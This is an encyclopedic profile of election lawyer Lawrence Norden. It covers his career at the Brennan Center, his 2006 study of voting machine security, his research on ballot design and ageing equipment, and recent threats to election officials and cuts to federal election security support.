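# Lawrence Norden: his career in election law and his work on voting machines, election administration and AI

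## Who is Lawrence Norden, and how did he come to lead the Brennan Center's elections program?

Lawrence Norden is an American lawyer who specialises in election administration, which runs from registering voters to counting and checking ballots. He is vice president of the Elections and Government Program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University (NYU) School of Law, and has worked at the Center since 2005. He became known for *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006), a study of the security of electronic voting machines. His later reports covered confusing ballots, ageing equipment, foreign interference and threats to election officials. Since about 2022, his program has also studied how artificial intelligence (AI) affects elections. He has testified before Congress and several state legislatures.

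### From bankruptcy law to voting machines

Norden majored in American history at the University of Chicago and then earned a law degree at NYU. He began his career as a corporate litigator at the New York firm Stroock & Stroock & Lavan, spent a year at a venture capital firm, and then handled bankruptcy litigation at the law firm Hahn & Hessen. This order of events comes from InfluenceWatch, a website where the conservative Capital Research Center profiles advocacy groups and their staff. Its profile relied largely on Norden's own LinkedIn page. He has also taught part-time, at the Benjamin N. Cardozo School of Law from 2003 to 2009 and at NYU since then.

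When Norden joined the Brennan Center in 2005, he took over an assessment of voting technology that Jeremy Creelan had conceived and launched. Creelan, deputy director of the Center's Democracy Program until February of that year, had left for private practice. Norden had led the project for about a year when its first results came out in 2006. His title was associate counsel, which was junior for someone chairing a task force of well-known computer scientists.

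Much of the country was buying voting machines at the time. States and localities run American elections, including federal ones. No national office counts the votes or chooses the equipment, and practice differs from state to state and often from county to county. The presidential election of 2000 was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida, where machines could not reliably read punch-card ballots. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states money to replace punch-card and lever machines and set minimum standards for voting systems in federal elections. States could get more time to comply, but the extensions ran out on 1 January 2006, as Terri Enns noted in *Primary Challenges*, a commentary on that year's Ohio primary. The act also created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that supports election administration and issues voluntary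 voting system standards.

Three kinds of machine competed for the money:

- A direct recording electronic machine (DRE) shows the ballot on a screen, usually a touch screen, and records the votes straight into computer memory.
- A DRE with a paper trail does the same but also prints each voter's choices, so that the voter can check the printout.
- With an optical scan system, voters mark paper ballots by hand and feed them into a scanner, which counts them.

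The first kind produces no paper record of each vote, so officials can't count the votes without relying on the machine's software. If the software miscounts, they have nothing independent to check it against. A paper record makes that check possible, but somebody still has to carry it out.

New York was choosing between electronic machines and optical scanners, with about $200 million in federal money at stake for machines and other improvements. *Voters Find Some Machines Harder to Use* (New York Times, 2006) reported that manufacturers had hired lobbyists and courted county election commissioners. New York required a "full-face" ballot, which shows every contest at once, so machines that present the choices screen by screen were ruled out. Norden told the newspaper that optical scanners were the best option under that rule, and that full-face electronic machines would lose thousands of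 votes at every election. He was already arguing about usability as much as hacking, because even a secure machine can lose votes if people misread it.

That autumn, Michael Waldman and Wendy Weiser, two of Norden's senior colleagues then and now, warned New York Times readers that local officials and poll workers were struggling with all the new machines, voter lists and rules (*Remember to Vote, Hope It Counts*, 2006).

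### From counsel to vice president

By September 2007, Norden was counsel in the Democracy Program and director of the Voting Technology Assessment Project, according to *Lawrence Norden*, his author page at The Nation. From 2011, he worked across the whole Democracy Program, according to InfluenceWatch. He also became the program's deputy director, though it is unclear exactly when. He still held that post after June 2017, since Worth's *Lawrence Norden* gives him that title and mentions a report he published that month.

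He then became director of the Center's Election Reform Program, and by April 2022 he was senior director of the Elections and Government Program, though an out-of-date U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) roster from December 2022 lists him as deputy director. He became vice president some time between April 2022 and May 2025. The earliest firmly dated use of that title is in the EAC's *Board of Advisors* (2025), a membership list of 5 May 2025. The Brennan Center for Justice's undated online biography also uses it. Profiles that still call him senior director, such as Just Security's *Lawrence Norden* and Aspen Digital's *Lawrence Norden*, are out of date.

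### The Center and the program

The family and former law clerks of Justice William J. Brennan Jr., for decades a leading liberal on the Supreme Court, founded the Brennan Center in 1995. It is part think tank, part public interest law firm and part advocacy group, so it may publish a study of a voting law, lobby against the law and challenge it in court. Waldman, a former speechwriter for President Bill Clinton, has led the center since 2005, the year Norden arrived.

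The Brennan Center is also large for its field. In the year to June 2024 it raised $52.3 million and spent $50.1 million, according to its 2024 annual report. Individuals and family foundations gave about three quarters of the money, and most of the rest came from other foundations and companies. The Center takes no money from government or from NYU, although it has an NYU address.

Norden's program covers election security, campaign finance, barriers to political participation, and disinformation. In recent years it has worked more on AI and on political violence, above all threats against the people who run elections. To address these threats, the Center supports the Committee for Safe and Secure Elections, which brings election officials together with police and sheriffs. In *Testimony of Lawrence Norden* (2026), his June statement to a Senate forum, he reported that the committee was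 holding nearly 100 trainings around the country and had written pocket guides to election law for police in all 50 states.

Weiser is vice president for democracy and oversees the Center's work on voting rights, redistricting and the courts. She and Norden have written together since at least 2014, including a March 2020 Politico article on how to protect that year's election. Daniel Weiner directs the Elections and Government Program and speaks for it on money in politics. Elizabeth Howard was its deputy director in November 2023, when senators sent her questions for the record of the Senate Rules Committee hearing *Ongoing Threats to Election Administration* (2023). Ian Vandewalker contributed with Norden to *Defending Democracies*, a 2021 Oxford University Press book on foreign interference. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer at the Center, works with Norden on AI.

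### Money in politics

Norden's best-known work outside election administration is "Five to Four", published in January 2016. He argued that six decisions of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts had changed how American campaigns raise and spend money, largely for the worse. The title refers to the narrow majorities in these decisions. The most famous of them, *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars the government from restricting political spending by corporations and other organisations when they do not coordinate it with a candidate.

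Defenders of the ruling hold that spending money on a political message is a form of speech, and that a government able to cap it could silence its critics. The Center replies that a few donors have gained far more influence than everyone else. In the Brennan Center for Justice's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), Weiner put spending by the 100 largest donors to federal races in the 2022 midterms at more than $1.2 billion, roughly 60 percent more than millions of small donors gave combined. In 2010, small donors had given far more than the top 100. These figures show a large change after the ruling but don't establish how much of it the ruling caused, since online fundraising and closer partisan competition also reshaped campaign money in those years. They also don't refute the free speech argument.

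His proposals mostly work within the Court's rulings. He has called for government contractors to disclose their political spending and for tax credits to encourage small donations. He also led the Center's part in a campaign for public financing of elections in New York, where the state now matches small contributions with public money.

### His seat on the EAC's board

The Center's biography lists Norden as a member of the EAC's Board of Advisors from 2019 to 2023, but other profiles describe him as a current member. Federal agencies, congressional leaders, and associations of state and local officials choose the board's 35 members. The board advises the commission but does not govern it.

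Official records mostly settle the dates of Norden's service on the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Board of Advisors, which was longer than the Brennan Center's dates indicate and had a gap. The Senate's Democratic leader first appointed him in May 2017, according to the Congressional Record's *Appointment* (2017). By August 2021 he held a different seat, one that the chair of the House Administration Committee fills, according to the Commission's *Board of Advisors* (2021). The *Board of Advisors* list of December 2022 still includes him. Republicans took control of the House, and therefore of that committee, the next month. The *Board of Advisors* list of September 2023 does not include him.

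He then returned to the board in a National Governors Association seat. Both of the association's seats were vacant in the *Board of Advisors* list of 28 March 2025, and he held one of them by 5 May. He still held it on the February 2026 roster, which the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Board of Advisors* (2026) page presented as current that August. The profiles that call him a member are therefore right, though some give the wrong job title.

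### Nonpartisan, liberal or both

In his 2026 Senate statement, Norden described the Center as "an independent, nonpartisan institute". Others commonly call it liberal, and InfluenceWatch, itself on the right, describes Norden as a "left-of-center election policy advocate". These descriptions are largely compatible, because in American usage a nonpartisan organisation backs no party or candidate but may still hold firm views on policy. The Center opposes the *Citizens United* ruling and voter ID laws that it considers too restrictive, and it made a priority of the Freedom to Vote Act, a bill that Democrats in Congress championed and Republicans blocked.

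Norden's own tone has sharpened too. The forum at which he spoke in June 2026 had "Trump Administration Chaos" in its title, and he opened by addressing Senator Alex Padilla, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee. He accused the administration of "a concerted effort to interfere with and undermine U.S. elections", citing actions including its demands for voter data and cuts to election security support. He also praised election officials "across all fifty states and party lines". A critic could fairly say he sounded like an opponent of the administration. He would presumably answer that a nonpartisan group has to object when a government interferes with elections, whichever party is in power.

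Norden can point to support from outside his own camp, but his board seats are generally weak evidence of it. Democrats in Congress gave him his first two, and the board's rules guarantee places to both sides, so he and Howard now sit with Donald McGahn, formerly White House counsel to President Trump, and Hans von Spakovsky, a prominent conservative critic of the Center's positions on voter fraud. The governors' association seat is stronger evidence, since governors of both parties belong to that body. His two main awards, from the Usability Professionals' Association in 2009 and the Election Verification Network in 2022, came from groups concerned with usable ballots and verifiable counts, so they show his standing among specialists but little about how Republicans see him.

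In 2009, Norden chaired a bipartisan election summit for Ohio's secretary of state and wrote its report. The Ohio Association of Election Officials, whose members come from both parties and would have had to carry out his recommendations, endorsed the report. The Columbus Dispatch also endorsed it and praised him for "following an independent path".

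## What did his 2006 study of voting machines find?

Norden's study found that the three types of electronic voting system officials were buying most often were all vulnerable to software attacks that could change the result of a close statewide election. It also found that fairly cheap precautions would make such attacks much harder, but few states or counties had adopted them.

Three publications share the title *The Machinery of Democracy*. The first, subtitled *Protecting Elections in an Electronic World*, is a report on security alone that Norden and a task force released in late June 2006. The second, a longer report from October 2006, restates the security findings in its opening chapter and adds chapters on accessibility, usability and cost, each the work of a separate task force. The third is a book that Norden wrote with Eric Lazarus, a consultant who was the security report's principal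 investigator. Academy Chicago published it.

### The task force

The Brennan Center convened the security task force in 2005. Besides Norden and Lazarus, it had 17 members, most of them computer scientists. They included Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method; Howard Schmidt, a former chief security officer of Microsoft and eBay; and Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security for a wide audience. The task force had members from two digital rights groups but none from voting machine manufacturers.

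As chair, Norden edited the report, and he and Lazarus asked election officials what the precautions would cost. Norden, a lawyer, left the computer science to specialists, but he got them to agree on a method and turned their results into advice that a county clerk could use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, extensively reviewed the study's method, analysis and text. The review was not fully independent, because two NIST scientists sat on the task force and others supplied material for the catalogue of attacks, helped structure the report and edited drafts. NIST told the Center that policy advice on voting systems was outside its mission, so Norden noted that readers should not attribute the recommendations to NIST staff.

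### How the task force measured an attack

The task force needed a way to compare very different threats, from a bribed poll worker to altered software. It worked in five steps:

1. It catalogued more than 120 threats to DREs, DREs with a paper trail, and optical scanners at polling places. These included corrupt software, wireless attacks, attacks on the computers that add up the totals, vote buying and tampering with paper ballots.
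2. It broke each attack into its necessary parts and estimated the smallest number of people who could carry out each part.
3. It worked out how many times the attackers would have to repeat the attack to reverse a statewide result, which gave a total number of people.
4. It asked election officials whether the steps and numbers were realistic, and changed some of them in response.
5. It added a set of countermeasures and counted again in the same way.

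The study counted "informed participants", people whose help an attack needs and who know enough about it to foil or expose it. A technician who unwittingly installs a corrupted update therefore doesn't count. The study treated attacks that need fewer informed participants as easier, because each extra person who knows the secret might reveal it.

### The governor's race in Pennasota

To make the counts concrete, the task force invented a state called Pennasota and a 2007 race for governor between Tom Jefferson and Johnny Adams. It based the state on the 2004 presidential results in ten battleground states. Jefferson won by 80,168 votes, with 1,769,818 (51.1 percent) to Adams's 1,689,650 (48.8 percent).

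Every vote switched from Jefferson to Adams narrows the gap by two, so an attacker would have to switch 40,085 votes, or about one in 86. An attacker who only destroyed Jefferson's votes would have to destroy twice as many. Suppose, for illustration, that a corrupt poll worker could switch 50 votes at one polling place without anyone noticing. The conspirators would have to do this about 800 times, with new accomplices in most places.

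Corrupt software avoids that problem, because one program can run on many machines. The study therefore found that software attacks were the least difficult way to change the result on all three systems, and Norden described the systems as equally vulnerable to them. The Washington Post's headline was "A Single Person Could Swing an Election". When Schneier presented the study on his blog in *Brennan Center Report on Security of Voting Systems*, one reader praised that headline as clearer than the report's own summary.

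Norden wrote that one countermeasure, routinely comparing a sample of paper records with the machine totals, would force an attacker to involve hundreds more informed participants. The attacker would have to change the paper records as well as the electronic count, and replacing paper in many places takes many people. The task force also ran its analysis on the 2004 presidential results in Florida, New Mexico and Pennsylvania, and its findings held there too.

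The worked example about polling-place scanners is less convincing. These scanners return a ballot if the voter has skipped a contest or marked too many candidates (an overvote), which cancels the vote in that contest. An attacker might switch this feature off so that voters can't correct their mistakes. The task force assumed that 4 percent of votes on every scanner would be lost and that all of them were Jefferson's. It put the loss at about 20,000 votes, too few to defeat him. But 4 percent of all the votes in Pennasota is about 138,000, easily enough to defeat him. The smaller figure may cover only some precincts. The conclusion that the attack would not defeat Jefferson is still reasonable, because mistakes would never all fall on one candidate. If the lost votes had split like the rest, his lead would have shrunk by only about 3,200.

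### Why paper needs audits

By 2006, campaigners had persuaded 26 states to require paper records of votes. Norden and the task force warned that these records achieved little without regular audits, which only 12 of those states required. The task force did not study recounts that candidates request, but acknowledged that cheap ones might also add security.

A small audit can detect tampering if officials choose the machines at random. If a tenth of the machines carry altered software and officials check 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are clean is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one percent. An attacker who knew in advance which machines officials would check could avoid them, so the task force wanted the selection to be random and open to public view. It also wanted the audit to begin by 9 a.m. on the day after the vote, to leave less time for tampering.

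Audits can miss an attack when the machine prints the paper record, because altered software could put the same false choice on the paper and in the memory. Voters could catch this by reading the printout, but few seem to do so, according to a 2005 paper by Ted Selker and Sharon Cohen that Norden cited. Norden proposed counting the printouts that voters had rejected. Even if only a small share of voters noticed the error, an audit of 2 percent of the records would turn up an unusual number of cancellations. Arnim Rupp, a reader of Schneier's blog, thought the report made this attack look too easy, since a single voter could show an official that the screen and the paper disagreed. This is a fair point, but it depends on voters checking the printout and complaining. Paper ballots marked by hand largely avoid the problem, because the voter makes the record.

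The task force recommended parallel testing for paperless machines because they leave nothing to audit. In parallel testing, officials take some machines out of service on election day, cast votes on them as realistically as they can and compare the results with what they entered. Only California, Maryland and Washington did this regularly statewide. The task force called it an imperfect defence, because sophisticated malicious software might detect the test and count votes correctly until it was over.

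The report also called for a ban on wireless components, which could let an attacker reach a machine during voting. Only New York and Minnesota had banned them on all machines. The task force thought switching them off was not enough, since corrupt software might switch them on again. Thirteen years later, the Brennan Center (2019) again called for routine audits and for a ban on wireless components in systems that record and count votes.

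The task force also recommended that no single company or consultant do key tasks for many counties, because an attacker could then reach them all from one place. It wanted officials to decide in advance what to do when records disagree, and had found no jurisdiction with adequate published procedures for this. It suggested that the paper record should prevail unless there was evidence of tampering with it, and that the state should hold a new election if tampering had probably changed the winner.

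Audits and parallel testing were cheap enough that cost was not a strong reason to refuse them. The registrar of voters in Clark County, Nevada, estimated that two auditors could review 60 votes in four hours. At $12 an hour each, that is $1.60 per vote checked, or about 3 cents per vote cast if officials check 2 percent. Such an audit would cost Pennasota roughly $110,000. Parallel testing in California cost about 12 cents per vote cast on a DRE. By comparison, some places paid as much as 92 cents to print a single ballot.

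### Were the threats only theoretical?

Manufacturers dismissed the report as speculation. Bob Cohen, a spokesman for their trade group, told the Washington Post that the weaknesses "would be extremely difficult to exploit" and that nobody had yet successfully attacked a voting system in a live election. David Bear of Diebold Election Systems, one of the largest manufacturers, said security depended on the whole election environment, not just the equipment.

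Bear overlooked the report's assumption that appropriate physical security and accounting procedures were already in place. Cohen's point about difficulty is better, and Norden accepted part of it, writing that such an attack would probably be technically and financially challenging, especially if the attacker wanted to avoid detection. But the task force examined the obstacles, including inspection and testing before the election, and judged that a determined attacker could overcome each of them. It pointed to successful attacks of the same kind on other computer systems. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the difficulty was enough protection in an election for governor or president.

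Cohen also claimed that no such attack had ever succeeded. Schneier replied that the lack of convincing evidence of fraud was the problem with machines that nobody could audit. He compared the manufacturers to software companies that had called reported flaws theoretical until researchers began publishing the details, which forced the companies to admit the problems. Schneier was defending a study he had worked on, but his reply is sound for paperless DREs, where a successful attack might leave no trace in the count. It has less force for systems with paper, where audits and recounts had some chance of exposing an attack, and it doesn't show that anyone had attempted one.

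Audits can also catch wrong totals that no one intended. Machines had already lost or miscounted votes because of faulty software, programming mistakes and breakdowns. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist on the task force, had told a NIST workshop in 2005 that almost anything an attacker might attempt could also happen by accident.

The participant count itself is more open to criticism. It has some merit because large conspiracies are hard to keep secret, and it gave election officials numbers they could question from experience. It also shows why a single point of control is dangerous. But it leaves out skill, money and access. An attack that needs one person with rare expertise and a job at a manufacturer ranks as easier than one that needs ten ordinary poll workers, though the ten may be easier to find. The count also doesn't account for differences in how likely participants are to talk.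 Ten members of a disciplined organisation may keep a secret better than three strangers.

The numbers were also expert estimates of the minimum, and the task force rated types of system without determining which attacks would work on which model. Another of Schneier's readers, who voted on paperless machines in Travis County, Texas, complained that this let local officials insist their own machines were fine. The results are therefore best read as a ranking of attacks by how much secrecy they require, not as estimates of how likely anyone is to carry one out.

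The test also measured only whether an attack could change a statewide winner. Far fewer votes can decide a local race, and an attacker might only want to cause delay or doubt. Voters can also lose their votes without an attack, and a large part of the October report covered this problem.

### Usability, accessibility and cost

For the October report, Norden and his colleagues surveyed hundreds of election officials, interviewed dozens more and read more than 35 recent contracts and bids. They concluded that officials had surprisingly little evidence about how well the machines they were buying worked, and that no system was best in every respect.

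They found that a voting machine's purchase price was usually a small part of what a county would spend on it over its lifetime. Ballots, programming, training, storage and transport made up most of the rest. DREs without a paper trail were always cheaper than similar machines with one. This was awkward given the security findings, because nobody could audit the cheapest DREs.

Norden reported that millions of Americans still could not vote independently and in secret on the machines in their precincts. Many had disabilities that the new equipment only partly accommodated. An audio ballot, for example, helps a blind voter but not one who is also deaf. A voter might also be able to mark a ballot on an accessible machine but need help submitting it. The accessibility task force advised officials to test every step with people who had a range of disabilities, using ballots as long as real ones.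 It also advised them to contractually require manufacturers to add better features later at little or no extra cost.

The usability chapter dealt with votes lost through voter confusion. Its main measure was the residual vote rate, the share of ballots with no valid vote in a contest, because the voter either chose too many candidates or left it blank. Some voters leave contests blank deliberately, so the rate overstates mistakes, but large differences between systems still suggest a problem with equipment or design. In precincts where more than 30 percent of voters were African American, the rate was as high as 4.1 percent where officials scanned ballots at a central office, compared with 0.9 percent where voters fed them into a scanner at the polling place. Norden suggested that the difference might arise because polling-place scanners can warn voters about overvotes and skipped contests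 and return the ballot, while central scanners can't.

Many of the remedies were simple. Norden and the usability task force told officials to test ballots on likely voters before printing them, write instructions in plain language and keep all the candidates for an office in one column. Voters made fewer mistakes when they filled in an oval than when they completed an arrow. Some voters chose a printed name and then wrote the same name on the write-in line, which many states treated as an overvote. The task force wanted clearer instructions to prevent this, and changes in state law so that officials would count such a ballot when the voter's choice was plain.

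## What did he do for election administration after 2006?

After 2006, Norden turned from the security of voting machines to the people who use them and the officials who run them. He studied how badly designed ballots cause people to lose their votes, chaired a reform summit in Ohio and pressed Congress to help pay for machines that leave a paper record. Nearly all American votes now have one, a change Norden argued for for years. Federal money, state decisions and a rise in postal voting also drove that change, and it is impossible to say how much his reports contributed. His influence is easier to trace in New York, where the state agreed to rewrite a confusing message on its voting machines after the Brennan Center and its allies sued.

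### Votes lost to a warning message

Norden began his work on ballot design with *Better Ballots* (2008), which he wrote with the political scientist David Kimball, the usability specialist Whitney Quesenbery and Margaret Chen. In 2010, New York was replacing its lever machines, which did not allow overvotes, with optical scanners. That June, the Center, the state NAACP and other groups warned that the scanners would lead to tens of thousands of lost votes in the autumn, according to a press release on Common Dreams (2010). The groups also sued the state.

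Federal law requires a polling-place machine to tell voters about an overvote, explain its effect and let them correct it. New York's scanners displayed the words "Over Voted Ballot" above two buttons, a green one with a check mark labeled "Accept" and a red one with an X labeled "Don't Cast". Voters who wanted to save their vote had to press red. If they pressed green, the machine took the ballot and discarded their choice in the overvoted contest. The Center for Civic Design's *Usability matters* pointed out that the message also failed to explain that the vote would not count.

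In *Design Deficiencies and Lost Votes* (December 2011), Norden and Sundeep Iyer used data from the lawsuit to check the groups' prediction. They estimated that about 20,000 New Yorkers lost their vote for governor in 2010. They also estimated that there were 50,000 to 60,000 overvotes across all contests, though one voter could account for several of these.

Both figures are extrapolations. Only 34 of the state's 62 counties supplied usable data, and in those counties 0.4 percent of ballots had an overvote for governor. Officials also had no figures for more than half the election districts in Queens and Brooklyn. The missing districts had more non-white voters, who overvoted more often elsewhere, so Norden and Iyer thought their New York City total was probably too low.

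Norden and Iyer estimated that about one in 100 Black and Hispanic voters in the city lost their vote for governor, more than twice the rate for white voters. Ballots are secret, so they inferred this from census data and the results in each district. In two Bronx districts, nearly 40 percent of the votes for governor were overvotes. Confusion alone seems unlikely to explain such a high rate, and they acknowledged that a machine or procedural error can record an overvote when the voter didn't cast one.

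Their best evidence that the wording mattered came from Ohio. People who vote by mail get no warning from a machine, so a useful warning should make overvotes rarer at the polls than by mail. In the 2010 race for governor, overvotes were roughly as common at the polls as by mail in the counties with a confusing message, but much rarer at the polls in the counties with a clearer one. The clearer message told voters that the ballot was "not properly marked" and that they could pull it out to make changes.

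| Ohio county | Machine's message | Overvotes at the polls | Overvotes by mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | Confusing | 1.19% | 1.09% |
| Allen | Confusing | 0.78% | 1.01% |
| Cuyahoga | Confusing | 0.53% | 0.57% |
| Hamilton | Clearer | 0.23% | 0.47% |
| Williams | Clearer | 0.14% | 0.74% |

Five counties are a small sample, and the two groups also used different machines, so the message may not explain the whole gap.

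Ballot layout also mattered. New York elected two senators on the same day in 2010. The ballot listed the candidates for Charles Schumer's seat in one row and those for Kirsten Gillibrand's seat in two, and some voters apparently marked one candidate in each of the two rows. New York City had an estimated 1,567 overvotes in Schumer's contest and 3,350 in Gillibrand's. Norden and Iyer wanted the state to let officials put each contest in a single row, and wanted counties to publish overvotes by district and investigate high rates.

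When the report came out, the state elections board had already agreed to a new message that would tell voters in plain words that they had filled in too many ovals and that their vote would not count. The lawsuit is therefore a more likely cause of the change than the report. Overvotes fell steeply in 2012, and the Brennan Center's *Better Design, Fewer Lost Votes* (2013) attributed the drop to the design of both the ballots and the machines.

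Norden, Quesenbery and Kimball extended the argument to the whole country in the Brennan Center's *Better Design, Better Elections* (2012). They estimated that poor design had contributed to the loss of several hundred thousand votes in recent national elections. In 2008 and 2010 combined, officials also rejected the absentee or provisional ballots of as many as 400,000 people because of technical mistakes with forms and envelopes. (Officials set provisional ballots aside until they have checked that the voter is eligible.) In East St. Louis, Illinois, one voter in ten skipped the 2008 Senate contest by mistake because its heading was inadequate, according to the Center's press release on Common Dreams (2012).

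The remedies were cheap enough for officials to adopt before that November's election, and North Carolina had already shown that fewer votes could be lost even with a bad ballot. Voters there had to mark their choice for president separately, and many had missed it in earlier elections. In 2008, poll workers explained the rule aloud and on slips of paper they handed out. The Brennan Center's *Better Design Slideshow* estimated that this saved up to 50,000 votes in a state that Barack Obama won by about 14,000. That estimate depends on how many people would otherwise have skipped the contest, which is hard to know for an election that attracted so much interest.

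### The Ohio summit

Two years before the New York study, Norden had worked on a wider range of problems in Ohio. Jennifer Brunner, the secretary of state, asked him to chair the public meetings she held in December 2008 and March 2009 to review the 2008 election. Norden and Jessie Allen's *Final Report 2008–2009 Ohio Election Summit and Conference* (2009) drew on testimony and on interviews with election officials, voting rights advocates and academics.

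Most participants wanted the state to act first on early voting, the statewide voter registration database, provisional ballots and voter ID, and the recruitment and training of poll workers. Post-election audits came next. On many issues, Norden and Allen described where the two sides agreed and what research might resolve their remaining disagreements. For example, they recommended that Ohio study automatic voter registration.

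The Ohio Association of Election Officials agreed that these areas were ready for reform and that the framework should be "the basis for the future of election reforms in Ohio". The association supported the list of priorities without committing to every idea in the report. Other endorsers included the League of Women Voters of Ohio, Common Cause, Verified Voting and five professors, one of whom was Kimball, Norden's regular co-author.

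Brunner issued her own proposals that April, drawing on suggestions from Norden, the association, county commissioners and experts in her office, as Adam Fogel (2009) reported in *Ohio SoS Releases Elections Report*. In August, she and two state representatives introduced an elections bill that drew on the summits, according to the Brennan Center's *New Ohio Election Bill Draws on Bipartisan Summit and Conference* (2009). Norden testified on the bill in October. The bill shows that his work helped set the agenda in Ohio, but not that the state's elections changed.

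### Machines past their prime

Many counties had bought their equipment with federal money from 2002, so it was aging at about the same time. In 2014, a presidential commission warned of an "impending crisis". In *America's Voting Machines at Risk*, Norden and Christopher Famighetti (2015) tried to measure the problem. They interviewed more than 100 election officials and dozens of technology experts, and compared lists of the equipment each place used in 2006 and 2015.

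The experts thought most of the machines would last closer to 10 years than 20. Norden and Famighetti found that 43 states would be using at least some machines that were 10 or more years old in the 2016 election. In most of those states, the majority of election districts had machines that old. The officials worried about freezes, long lines and touch screens that registered the wrong candidate, though nobody they interviewed expected a nationwide breakdown. Old machines could also be insecure. Virginia had just withdrawn approval from a system used in 24 percent of its precincts because an outsider could access it wirelessly.

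Norden and Famighetti estimated that new machines would cost more than $1 billion, though lower running costs might offset part of that. Jurisdictions in at least 31 states wanted to buy them within five years, but officials in 22 of those states didn't know where the money would come from. They advised officials who couldn't afford new machines to store, maintain and test the old ones carefully, and those who could to plan early and buy jointly. They also urged the federal government to simplify certification.

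In Roll Call's *Outdated voting machines could pose headaches in 2016* (2015), Norden said that the report might worry many readers and that this could be useful. Any worry it caused did little to speed up replacement at first. In June 2017, 41 states still had machines at least 10 years old, according to the Brennan Center's *America's Voting Machines At Risk* (2017), a presentation to the National Academies.

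### Russia and the case for paper

By then, Russia had given Congress a stronger reason to act. American intelligence agencies reported in January 2017 that Russian intelligence had accessed parts of several state or local election boards' systems, though not systems that count votes. There was no evidence that the attacks had changed any vote totals.

Norden and Ian Vandewalker (2017), in *Securing Elections from Foreign Interference*, examined two potential targets, voting machines and voter registration databases. An attacker who altered the databases could stop eligible people from voting or cause chaos at the polls without changing any votes. The report drew on a survey of earlier attacks and interviews with more than a dozen officials and security experts. Fourteen states still used paperless DREs, only 26 required audits of paper records, and an estimated 41 used registration databases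 that were at least a decade old. Some local offices ran software so old that its makers no longer fixed security flaws.

Norden and Vandewalker asked Congress to help pay for replacing the paperless machines. They wanted states to audit their paper records, something Norden had wanted since 2006, and to examine every route into their registration systems. James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, wrote the report's foreword, and Senator Mark Warner submitted the report for the record of a Senate hearing. Norden and Vandewalker returned to the subject in their 2021 chapter for *Defending Democracies*.

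Much of what they asked for has since happened. Benjamin Hovland of the EAC told a House committee in May 2026 that states have used federal security grants since 2018 to replace paperless machines and protect their registration databases. In an analysis quoted by Election Law Blog, the Center estimated that the share of votes with a paper record rose from 82 percent in 2016 to 93 percent in 2020. The Center attributed the rise mainly to new machines, but more people also voted by mail in 2020, and mail ballots are on paper.

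These changes matched the report's advice, but the need for them was already clear from the Russian attacks, and many others were calling for them. The Department of Homeland Security had taken one important step before the report came out. In January 2017 it classed election systems as critical infrastructure, which gave election offices access to federal security help.

Norden told the journalist Justin Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that virtually every vote in the country now has a paper record and that Louisiana is really the only exception. This is nearly right. PolitiFact also names Louisiana as the only place with paperless machines, but Ballotpedia's *Voting machines*, which uses Verified Voting data, lists some in Indiana for November 2026 as well. Votebeat (2025) also mentioned a few counties in Texas, Mississippi and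 Tennessee, and cited Verified Voting's estimate that more than 95 percent of voters use paper.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the figure at 96 percent. Louisiana has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so either a fair number of paperless machines are used elsewhere or the data are older. The 96 percent includes 27 percent who use ballot marking devices, which print the voter's choices from a screen. Those printouts are a good check only if voters read them, which is the weakness Norden described in 2006.

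Voting machines are still ageing. Michigan Public's *Replacing aging U.S. voting equipment will take years and billions of dollars* (2026) reports that some of Louisiana's equipment is 30 years old.

### Threats to the people who run elections

Since the 2020 election, when Donald Trump and his allies falsely claimed that officials had rigged the result, Norden's program has surveyed local election officials about their safety. In the latest survey, 32 percent reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, down from 38 percent in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). Abuse here includes demeaning comments, so the share who had received threats, 14 percent, is a better guide to the danger. About two thirds of that group, or roughly one in 11 of all the officials surveyed, had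 been threatened in person, most often at the office.

The Brennan Center emailed 8,760 officials in early 2026, and fewer than one in ten (834) responded (*Local Election Officials Survey*, 2026). It weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size and reported a margin of error of 3 points. The fall from 38 to 32 percent is probably too large to be chance. But officials who have been threatened may be more likely to respond, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

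Half the officials worried about political leaders interfering in their work. In the 2024 survey, 63 percent had a similar worry, according to revised figures from the Brennan Center (2025).

### The loss of federal support

Officials now get much less federal help with these problems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, became the main source of federal security support for election offices. In 2023 and 2024 it carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for them, as Norden (2026) recounted in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*, his April testimony to a forum of House Democrats. CISA also funded a network that let election offices warn one another about attacks.

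The Trump administration began to withdraw this support in early 2025. It cut the network's funding and dismissed CISA's election experts or put them on leave. In his June testimony to the Senate forum, Norden said the administration had also closed federal units that tracked foreign influence operations, "leaving states blind" to what adversaries were doing. The White House has since proposed ending CISA's election security program in the 2027 budget, according to Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support 'destroyed' ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

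Congress told CISA in April 2026 to keep the program going. By September, the agency had sent the network none of the more than $39.6 million meant for it, according to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026). Trump also dismissed the EAC's three remaining commissioners in July, as Issue One's *2026 election health check* (2026) reported.

Accounts differ on whether the states have filled the gap. Hendrix told Norden that state election administrators at a recent conference had broadly agreed that states were ready for the midterms. At least 13 states had paid for security services and warnings from a similar network by April. But in the Center's survey, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local government had given them no extra resources to make up for the cuts, and only 6 percent thought the response had fully replaced what they had lost. Both accounts may be true,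 since a state can be well prepared while its smaller counties are not. Norden accepts that states are responsible for elections but argues that they cannot replace federal intelligence on foreign threats.

Money alone may not restore the old arrangement. When hackers broke into an Arizona election website in June 2025, the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, delayed telling CISA because his office no longer trusted the agency. Norden told Hendrix that many officials would now refuse federal help.

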